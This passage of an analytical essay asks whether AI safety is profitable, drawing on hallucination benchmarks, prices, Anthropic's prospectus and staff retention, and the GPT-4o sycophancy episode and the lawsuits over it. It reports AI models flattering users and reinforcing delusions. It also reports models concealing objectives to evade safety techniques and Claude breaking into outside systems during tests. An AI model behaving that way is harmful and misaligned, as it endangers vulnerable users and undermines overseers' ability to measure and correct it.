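The overall ranking gives a lab little reason to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 5% of its index on avoiding guesses, 10% on the share of factual questions a model gets right, and 25% on coding. Cutting a guessing rate from 59% to 11% would add about 2.4 points, or less if the model also lost some right answers. Leading models are often only a point or two apart, so that gain could change their order, but a lab has much more to gain from better coding.

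The results fit this. GPT-6.2 Astra placed second overall in November, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though its guessing rate was nine points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Google's guessing rate nearly tripled from Argon to Carbon, while its overall score rose nine points. The choice of index also matters. When Argon appeared in September, it tied with GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes partly to fewer hallucinations. Four weeks later the firm introduced a new version of the index, on which Argon was seven points behind.

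### What a buyer can see

Labs advertise reliability, so they evidently expect some customers to care about it, but the advertised figures are hard to use. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, while the rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Artificial Analysis later reported a rate of 50% for GPT-6 Astra. The 2% and 50% figures can both be correct, because a hallucination rate depends on the questions asked and the denominator used, but a purchasing manager can learn very little from them.

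A client cannot judge reliability from the wording of the answers either. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed doubt in only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Answers that expressed no doubt were still wrong 40.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for those that did. Expressions of doubt scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When questions left out information the models needed, only 5.7% of attempted answers stated an assumption or noted that something was missing.

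A company that needs correct answers must therefore check them itself, and the labour of checking adds to the cost of using an unreliable model. A model that made fewer errors would reduce that cost only if the company knew it could safely check less. Akerlof argued that used-car buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one, and the same problem applies here. Independent tests such as AA-Omniscience are one way for a careful lab to prove that its model makes fewer errors.

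### What buyers have paid

Prices show no clear premium for reliability. Google charges the same standard price for Carbon and Argon, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, although Argon guesses less. GPT-6.2 Astra costs twice as much per token as either. However, Carbon uses more tokens, and a typical task on it cost about 1.2 times as much as on GPT-6 Astra. These comparisons cannot isolate the value of reliability, because the models also differ in ability, speed and the customers they attract.

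OpenAI's own prices don't show much more clearly whether customers will pay for fewer wrong answers. Earlier in 2026, its GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience but a guessing rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder reported that it still cost about 20% more to use than its predecessor. In September, OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The new model hallucinated significantly less, but it was also better at coding, and LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a French trade-press review, judged that the higher price overshadowed these improvements. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a higher guessing rate and a 20% lower price. OpenAI may have cut the price because customers wanted a discount for the extra guesses, but it may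 equally have been responding to cheaper rivals.

Sales figures would be better evidence than list prices, but the obvious ones cover the wrong period. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, reports strong cloud growth at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in the third quarter of 2026. Neither Argon nor Carbon can explain that growth, because the quarter ended on 30 September, the day Artificial Analysis reported that Google was releasing Argon to selected users, and Carbon followed four weeks later. Contracts in which the provider refunds clients for errors would be more informative.

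*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is further evidence that businesses pay for the mistakes of the AI they use. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a page or from a chatbot. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot probably did not use a modern language model, but the same reasoning would apply to one that did. The airline's position closely resembles that of Tsoy's travel agencies, although the sum was far too small to affect an airline's choice of software.

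Lawyers have paid more for AI errors. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a public tracker that had counted 1,598 US court cases with citations invented by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The article is not a strong source, since the 4.2% rate in its title conflicts with the 11% that Artificial Analysis gives for Carbon. If the count is roughly right, the increase mainly reflects more lawyers using AI and does not show that models are getting worse.

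The sanctions fell on the lawyers, as Tsoy's assumption about who bears the harm predicts. A penalty of that size gives a law firm good reason to pay more for a model that rarely invents a case. But the firm can also have someone look up every citation before filing, which protects it whichever model it uses and brings the more careful lab no extra revenue.

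## Anthropic's reputation for safety: customers and staff

Anthropic has long presented itself as the most responsible of the frontier labs, and people who argue that safety is profitable usually point to its success. Anthropic could profit from this reputation if customers prefer its models to similar ones. A law firm that cannot measure how often a model invents court cases, for example, might choose one by its maker's reputation. Anthropic could also profit if researchers join for less money or stay longer than they would elsewhere. Both possibilities became easier to examine in late 2026, when Anthropic went public and had to publish its accounts.

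### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus for that sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), Anthropic tells investors that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract business customers. It also warns that a safety lapse could do it disproportionate damage because of this reputation, and that its caution could slow improvements in its models' capabilities.

Each of these statements matches a term in the break-even test. New customers add profit on sales, and slower improvement is a cost of delay. The extra damage from a lapse raises the share of harm that Anthropic bears, since buyers may leave a lab known for safety over an accident they would forgive in a rival. Anthropic would lose its reputation for safety after such a lapse, so it has a stronger reason to prevent accidents than a lab without that reputation.

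Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which leads companies to word these documents more carefully than advertisements but also encourages them to list every risk they can think of. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of threats to the business in a filing of roughly 300. These threats include damage to Dario Amodei's reputation and the loss of customers over the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A statement that something *may* attract customers commits Anthropic to little and does not quantify the effect.

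Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well they behave. Customers who rely on the company's reputation are relying on those measurements. If the measurements got worse, Anthropic could keep its reputation for safety even after its models had become less safe.

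The prospectus is a poor guide to how much Anthropic will spend on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company wanted to sound like a normal business and played down its willingness to bear real costs. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. It can therefore pay for safeguards whose cost it never expects to recover, which means its spending doesn't prove that safety is profitable.

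### Growth in 2026

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* puts first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, which brings the total for the first nine months of 2026 to about $33 billion. Anthropic says more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 over a year, over 12 times as many as a year before. Businesses provide about 80% of its revenue, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

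These totals don't show whether Anthropic's safety reputation is valuable or worthless. If the reputation had accounted for 1% of third-quarter sales, it would have brought in $170 million, or about $26 million of profit at the company's adjusted operating margin of 15%. That would pay for a good deal of safety work, but nobody could detect its contribution in the accounts of a company whose sales had grown twelvefold.

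Models that Anthropic had released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. A reputation takes years to build, so customers were apparently paying for the newest abilities. But the figure doesn't show why they bought those abilities from Anthropic, because customers who came for safety would also move to the latest model.

The slowdown in the third quarter is a little more informative. Revenue grew 47%, compared with 144% in the second quarter. Percentage growth usually falls as a company gets larger, but the increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Mowshowitz blames a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and some customers objected to Anthropic's data-retention rules. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue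 growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. A company whose customers would pay extra for safety should face less pressure to cut prices.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's safety reputation did not protect its sales when its models fell behind. But the reputation itself may have changed that quarter, because Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Seasonal changes in demand may also have affected sales, and one quarter of data is not enough to separate these causes.

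### Coding skill and cloud contracts

Two investment firms have surveyed businesses that buy AI models, and each firm owns part of a lab that it ranks. *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) comes from Menlo Ventures, which Gülen (2025) describes in *Anthropic leads enterprise LLMs with 32% market share* as a major Anthropic investor. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) comes from Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI.

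| | Tully and colleagues | Wang, Kahl and Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2025 | January 2026 |
| Surveyor's stake | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Respondents | About 500 US business decision-makers | 100 executives at very large companies worldwide |
| Leading lab by spending | Anthropic, 40% | OpenAI, about 56% |
| Main reason given for Anthropic's gains | Coding | Rapid gains in ability, especially for software and data analysis |

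Each firm's survey gave first place to a company the firm had invested in. Both may still have reported honestly, because they surveyed different markets. Tully and colleagues included start-ups, while Wang, Kahl and Xu covered only large companies and left out the start-ups that sell AI coding tools, which are heavy users of Anthropic's models. The agreement in the last row is more persuasive, because the two firms have opposite financial interests. Neither listed safety as the main reason for Anthropic's growth, although Menlo would have had no obvious reason to hide safety's role.

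Tully and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27% over the same period. Anthropic held an estimated 54% of the market for coding, compared with 21% for OpenAI. Anthropic's models had led the coding rankings for 18 months, starting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The company had presented itself as the safety-minded lab since 2021, so the timing of its growth fits its lead in coding better than its reputation for safety.

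Wang, Kahl and Xu also found that 75% of Anthropic's customers were using one of its two newest models, while 46% of OpenAI's customers were using its newest. Many of OpenAI's customers had kept older models that still worked well enough. Anthropic's customers therefore seem unusually interested in having the latest abilities. The companies often used several labs' models, and 81% used at least three families of models. A buyer could therefore choose Claude for code and keep another lab's model for customer support, without having to judge Anthropic as a whole.

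Distribution through cloud providers may also have helped. In March 2024, only about 40% of the companies surveyed were comfortable with a lab hosting its models for them directly. Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, offers Claude to its cloud customers, so they could adopt it without starting a relationship with a young company. By January 2026, about 80% were comfortable dealing directly with a lab. Wang, Kahl and Xu interpret the change as growing trust, but they describe trust in frontier labs generally, including OpenAI, and a gain that rivals share gives a single lab no advantage over them.

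### What buyers will pay to protect

Menlo's 2024 survey, quoted in Willison (2024), has the most favourable survey result for the safety explanation. Security and safety was the motive companies cited most often for switching models, at 46%, followed by price at 44%, performance at 42% and expanded capabilities at 41%. But that answer combined safety with security, which includes keeping a client's own data from leaking, while performance and capabilities were separate answers even though both describe a better model. Menlo also linked some of the switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet becoming the best model available. The following year it concluded that performance determined which lab companies chose, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*.

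Asking people for their reasons is a weak method, since an executive may mention safety because it sounds responsible. A choice experiment avoids some of this problem. Researchers offer people products whose features and prices vary independently, then calculate how large a price cut would make up for a missing feature. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) used this method with subscriptions to AI assistants. A promise that no human would review their conversations was worth $11.20 a month to people, avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and keeping their data out of training was worth $2.97. Price was still the main reason for 38% of the choices.

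*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) had people bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data. Their average bid was close to what the expected loss justified, and users of the personalised service bid more than that. A real lab, however, can promise only to make leaks less likely, which is worth less and is much harder for a customer to check.

Trust seems to affect whether people pay for AI more than how much they pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey with about 2,400 usable responses on payment, each additional unit of trust in AI was associated with 52% higher odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee. Among people who would pay something, trust had no clear relationship with the amount. If trust in a particular lab works the same way, a reputation for safety would bring in more customers without allowing higher prices. But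 the survey measured trust in AI generally, so it cannot show that one lab would win customers from another.

People in these studies were paying to protect themselves, so the results show that some safety features can earn money, but not that customers would pay to prevent a stranger from using the model in a cyberattack. An experimenter could test this by offering equally capable models with different prices and different records of harm to outsiders. Business buyers would be the most useful participants, because they provide most of Anthropic's revenue.

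### Selling with warnings

*Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) describes how the company's safety stance could help its business even if customers ignore it. Thompson, who writes about technology companies' strategies, thinks frontier labs could struggle to cover their costs. Other developers, mostly Chinese, imitate the best models soon after release and give the results away, so a lab has to keep producing better models and sell them hard. Thompson argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety lets it pursue its business interests aggressively, because staff who think the world is safer with their company at the frontier can regard winning customers as part of the mission.

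Thompson's example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026 and called too dangerous to release publicly. Two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Cynics see such warnings as marketing, and calling a model too dangerous to sell does advertise its capabilities. Thompson sympathises with the cynics but accepts that the model's skill at finding security flaws may have justified a cautious release. Whether or not the warning was marketing, Anthropic can profit from its image even if no customer prefers the safer product. The profit would come from a motivated company or a reputation for powerful models, and safeguards that prevent accidents would not necessarily increase it.

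Warnings may also put customers off. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that a company that keeps mentioning safety reminds people of danger. The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements, since any of these might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security, at a time of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

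The comparison is weaker for Anthropic's main customers. A holidaymaker can avoid thinking about crashes, but a bank's purchasing department has to ask what could go wrong with a model, whether or not the seller mentions it. Gioino cites polls showing widespread distrust of AI, but they don't establish that Anthropic's warnings caused it. Amodei blames the distrust on the industry delivering too few of the benefits it has promised. Anthropic's sales also grew twelvefold while he was issuing the warnings, so any loss of customers was small compared with the other influences on demand.

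Even if the warnings do reduce demand for AI, they could still be profitable for Anthropic. Because the labs share a reputation, the lost sales would be spread across all of them, while only Anthropic would gain from looking safer than its rivals. Pan Am's history is more relevant to the risk of a lapse that Anthropic describes in its prospectus. Any airline would have suffered after Lockerbie, but Pan Am had been advertising its security, so people also held its promises against it.

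### Which labs keep their researchers

A reputation for safety could also lower what Anthropic spends on staff. Few people know how to train frontier models, and rivals offer some of them enormous sums to move. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire's retention figures give the share of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later. OODA Loop reports a second SignalFire measure from 2025, the number of engineers each company hired for every one it lost.

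*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar comparison by Zeki Data, a British firm. Zeki Data used public information on 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, leaving out managers, interns and non-technical staff.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff remaining after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 64% | 78% |
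| Engineers hired per engineer lost, 2025 (SignalFire) | 2.68 | 2.18 | 2.07 | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| Researchers and engineers hired per departure, 2025 (Zeki) | 22 | 5.7 | 3 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

Anthropic leads on every measure, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the source. Its ratio of hires to departures is 2.68 in one dataset and 22 in the other. The firms behind the datasets count different jobs, and both rely on what people disclose about their careers, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. Anthropic's retention rate is only two percentage points higher than that of DeepMind, which has not built its public image around safety to the same extent.

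Ratios of hires to departures also flatter a growing company. If two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year, the one that doubles in size has hired 1,100 people and scores 11. The one that grows by 10% has hired 200 and scores 2. Their staff were equally likely to leave. A simple formula removes this effect:

> departures as a share of starting staff = growth rate / (hires per departure − 1)

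Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% a year at OpenAI since 2022. Combined with the 2025 ratios, these rates imply annual departures equal to about 7% of starting staff at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. The calculation is rough because the growth rates and ratios cover different periods, but it suggests that fast growth does not explain all of Anthropic's lead.

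Staff moves between labs also favour Anthropic. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). SignalFire expected some imbalance, because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. In Zeki's more recent data, 25% of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Safety can hardly explain why nearly as many went to Meta as to Anthropic.

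### Separating the mission from the money

Anthropic kept its staff in 2025 without matching the highest offers. When Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was personally recruiting researchers from other labs that summer, Amodei refused to match his offers, saying that doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues. Turning down a higher salary is what one would expect of employees who stay for the mission.

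But they also owned shares. Anthropic was valued at $170 billion at the time, according to OODA Loop, and at about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of public trading in November 2026. Its value rose tenfold, although each existing share gained less because the company had issued new ones. An employee who expected even part of this increase had a good financial reason to reject Meta's cash. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving for large cash offers and for pre-IPO stock in OpenAI and Anthropic. They also mentioned low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Nolan does not report safety as a reason for leaving.

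OpenAI is a better comparison than Google or Meta because its staff also held shares in a private company whose value was rising quickly. It kept 67% of the people in SignalFire's sample, 13 percentage points less than Anthropic, which is some evidence that something besides shares kept people at Anthropic. It might have been safety, but many of Anthropic's first employees also knew one another from earlier work. OpenAI's troubles in those years, including the brief dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, may also explain some of the gap.

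Anthropic's mission also costs it money. The company matches its employees' charitable donations, which appeals to the many staff who come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. The scheme added $2 billion in non-cash charges to the third-quarter accounts, or nearly $400,000 for each of more than 5,000 employees. Any estimate of what Anthropic saves by attracting people with these values should subtract this cost, although it isn't spending on safety.

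### Experiments on responsible employers

Field experiments can separate the effect of an employer's values from the effect of its pay by offering people the same job and changing only what they learn about the company. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, did this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people complete small tasks for small payments. Acting as a company, Burbano recruited workers for a short survey, then offered them up to 30 cents for a one-minute task interpreting an image. Only some workers first saw a message about the company's donations to charity.

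Each worker then marked which payments, from 0 to 30 cents, they would accept. Burbano picked the payment at random and gave the job only to workers who had agreed to that amount. Workers had good reason to answer honestly, because asking for more than they needed could lose them the job but could not raise their pay.

The final sample contained 434 workers. Those who saw no message wanted 15.8 cents on average, and those who saw one wanted 14.0 cents, about 11% less. This difference barely met the loosest common standard for statistical significance. The effect was clearer among workers with perfect approval ratings, who normally asked for 6.9 cents more than the rest. The message removed 6.1 cents of that premium. In a second experiment, freelancers on a site with larger jobs bid 44% less after learning about a real start-up's social responsibility.

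Answers to Burbano's follow-up questions suggest that workers took the donations as a sign that the company would treat them fairly. If so, the benefit doesn't depend on hiring unselfish people. A researcher who cares little about AI risk might still prefer a lab known for keeping its promises.

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people asked for details, and each received an email offering $11 or $15 an hour, chosen at random. Half of the versions included four extra sentences explaining that the company worked with charities and charged them only what the work cost.

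The extra sentences increased applications by about 25%. Raising the wage by 36%, from $11 to $15, increased them by about 32%. Hedblom and colleagues then hired 170 of the applicants, who spent up to ten days recording details from street photographs. The researchers estimated from the workers' speed, accuracy and hours that those recruited with the extra sentences cost about 25% less per unit of output. At that rate, a company with more than 411 such workers could profit from a $1 million annual social responsibility programme, a budget of about $2,400 per worker.

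These are private returns from an employer's values, with pay held constant. If a frontier lab had 5,000 employees costing $500,000 each per year, an 11% saving would come to $275 million a year. But a minute of image interpretation is a poor model for a career in AI research. The workers in both experiments were also learning about an employer they didn't know, whereas AI researchers already know the labs' reputations and often have friends who work there.

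Charity is also an imperfect stand-in for safety, because a donation doesn't change the job, while safety rules can delay a researcher's project or prevent its release. Some researchers will dislike that. An employer's social responsibility can also lead some employees to misbehave at work, according to research by List and Momeni that Hedblom and colleagues cite. This finding resembles Thompson's idea that belief in a good cause can license aggressive conduct.

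### When safety-minded staff leave

Losing the trust of safety-minded staff can hurt a lab, and it has hurt OpenAI the most. Seven of its employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan, for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), that the group left mainly because they believed OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Menlo estimates that within five years, businesses were spending more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's.

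More researchers followed. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI until he resigned in May 2024. He said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and he joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI might have kept some of these people if it had invested more in safety. Nobody can reliably estimate that benefit, since the founders might have left anyway to start their own company and own shares in it.

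Anthropic now faces the same problem. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, but it has since grown to more than 5,000 people. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture. SignalFire (2026) finds that frontier labs now have sales, marketing and design staffs much like those of large technology companies. People in these jobs may have joined for many reasons, so retention among the researchers hired before 2023 is weak evidence about them.

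Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns, and his departure was reported around the world. On 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher and critic of the race to the top, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it had sought to create a race to the top and remained true to its vision.

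The dispute is about Anthropic's core business. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company plans to use its AI to develop better AI, and will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it recruit the people most likely to object to this plan. When one of them resigns in protest, the company loses a researcher and its reputation for safety suffers.

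The retention figures are too early to show how serious this is. The employees in SignalFire's sample joined before the spring of 2023, and Zeki's ratio for Anthropic is from 2025, before the resignation and the share sale. Once employees are free to sell their shares, the prospect of a larger payout will give them less reason to stay, and the number who do stay will be better evidence of how much the mission matters to them.

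## OpenAI's GPT-4o: flattery, lawsuits and liability

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. People who tried the update before its release had liked it. The InstructGPT answers that users preferred had also been more accurate, but with GPT-4o OpenAI had to choose between what users liked and what was good for them. Relatives of ChatGPT users who died have since sued OpenAI, and the threat of paying damages could give it an incentive to protect users when their preferences do not.

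### How a flattering model reached everyone

OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes the training in more detail. Each update to ChatGPT goes through reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

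Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests showed no problems. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and the results were good. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI decided that its testers' impressions did not outweigh the positive reaction from users, and later called this "the wrong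 call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, that OpenAI compared several candidates for the update. Users of the winner, known internally as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too prone to prolonging conversations and praising the user. A sycophancy test was feasible at the time, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

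OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about unearned praise, and one got a reply that a café serving soggy cereal had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Public ridicule got the fault fixed in less than a week, although users in the A/B test had liked the same model. One likely reason is that test users saw only the praise they received themselves, which is pleasant, while after the release people could laugh at the praise given to others. But OpenAI went back to a March version that Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic, so a milder flattery remained for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept that version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

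### What flattery did for use

By April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat the rate at which people returned each day or week as an important measure of success. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches this rate as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is reasonable for homework help, but the rate also rises when a lonely person cannot stop talking to ChatGPT.

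OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied heavy use the previous autumn by surveying more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and following 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab warns that these correlations do not establish cause, since people in distress may turn to a chatbot more often. The A/B test is therefore good evidence that HH brought people back, but there is much weaker evidence that the extra use harmed them.

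Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The chatbot told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and it told a recruiter that he had discovered a formula that would break the internet.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some upset users said that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a collection of headlines, reports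 that in November OpenAI told outside developers their access to GPT-4o would end on 16 February 2026.

The safer model also worried OpenAI's managers. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and customers can now choose its personality. The memo is good evidence that managers saw the loss of warmth as bad for business, but it doesn't establish how many users the safer model had lost, since OpenAI also faced stronger competitors that autumn.

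### The suits over harm to users

The first prominent suits over chatbots and young people were against Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued it in 2024 after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product, at least for claims about defects in its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, before any verdict, Character.AI, its founders and Google settled with Garcia and the plaintiffs in four other cases but did not immediately disclose the terms, ABC 17 News reported.

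In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which began in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he was planning. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, in which a family blames the upgrade to GPT-4o for a 23-year-old's mental illness and suicide.

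A February 2026 order in California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) placed *Raine* and other suits before a single judge. The proceeding began with twelve suits, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and had 33 by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest suits is over the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, so the change of model did not end the claims.

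The central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on *strict liability*, under which a maker pays for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case the families would have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The difference matters for incentives because a jury can't easily judge whether engineers gave a reward signal too much weight. Under strict liability, the jury would not have to answer that question, but it would still have to decide whether the design was defective.

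Other plaintiffs never used ChatGPT. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. It alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge allowed a separate suit over the two deaths to run alongside the state one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling was procedural and did not decide who was to blame.

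Families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits against OpenAI over a February 2026 school shooting. They say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also invoked the constitutional right to free speech, but a victim's widow argues that this right does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

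Because OpenAI was monitoring its users, the Tumbler Ridge families can accuse it of ignoring a warning. Its defence in Florida, by contrast, depends on not having known of the danger. If courts punished companies only for failing to act on what they knew, a lab could lower its legal risk by monitoring less. Courts can avoid this by also holding a lab responsible for dangers that reasonable monitoring would have found.

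Social media companies have long relied on Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's answers come from the company's own model, and Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also say that it used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to increase engagement, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Claims about misleading statements penalise a company for advertising safety it does not have, so a lab that promised nothing would have less to fear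 from them. They do give a lab that advertises safety a reason to make sure the advertising is true.

### Safeguards and what they cost

| Company | Change | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
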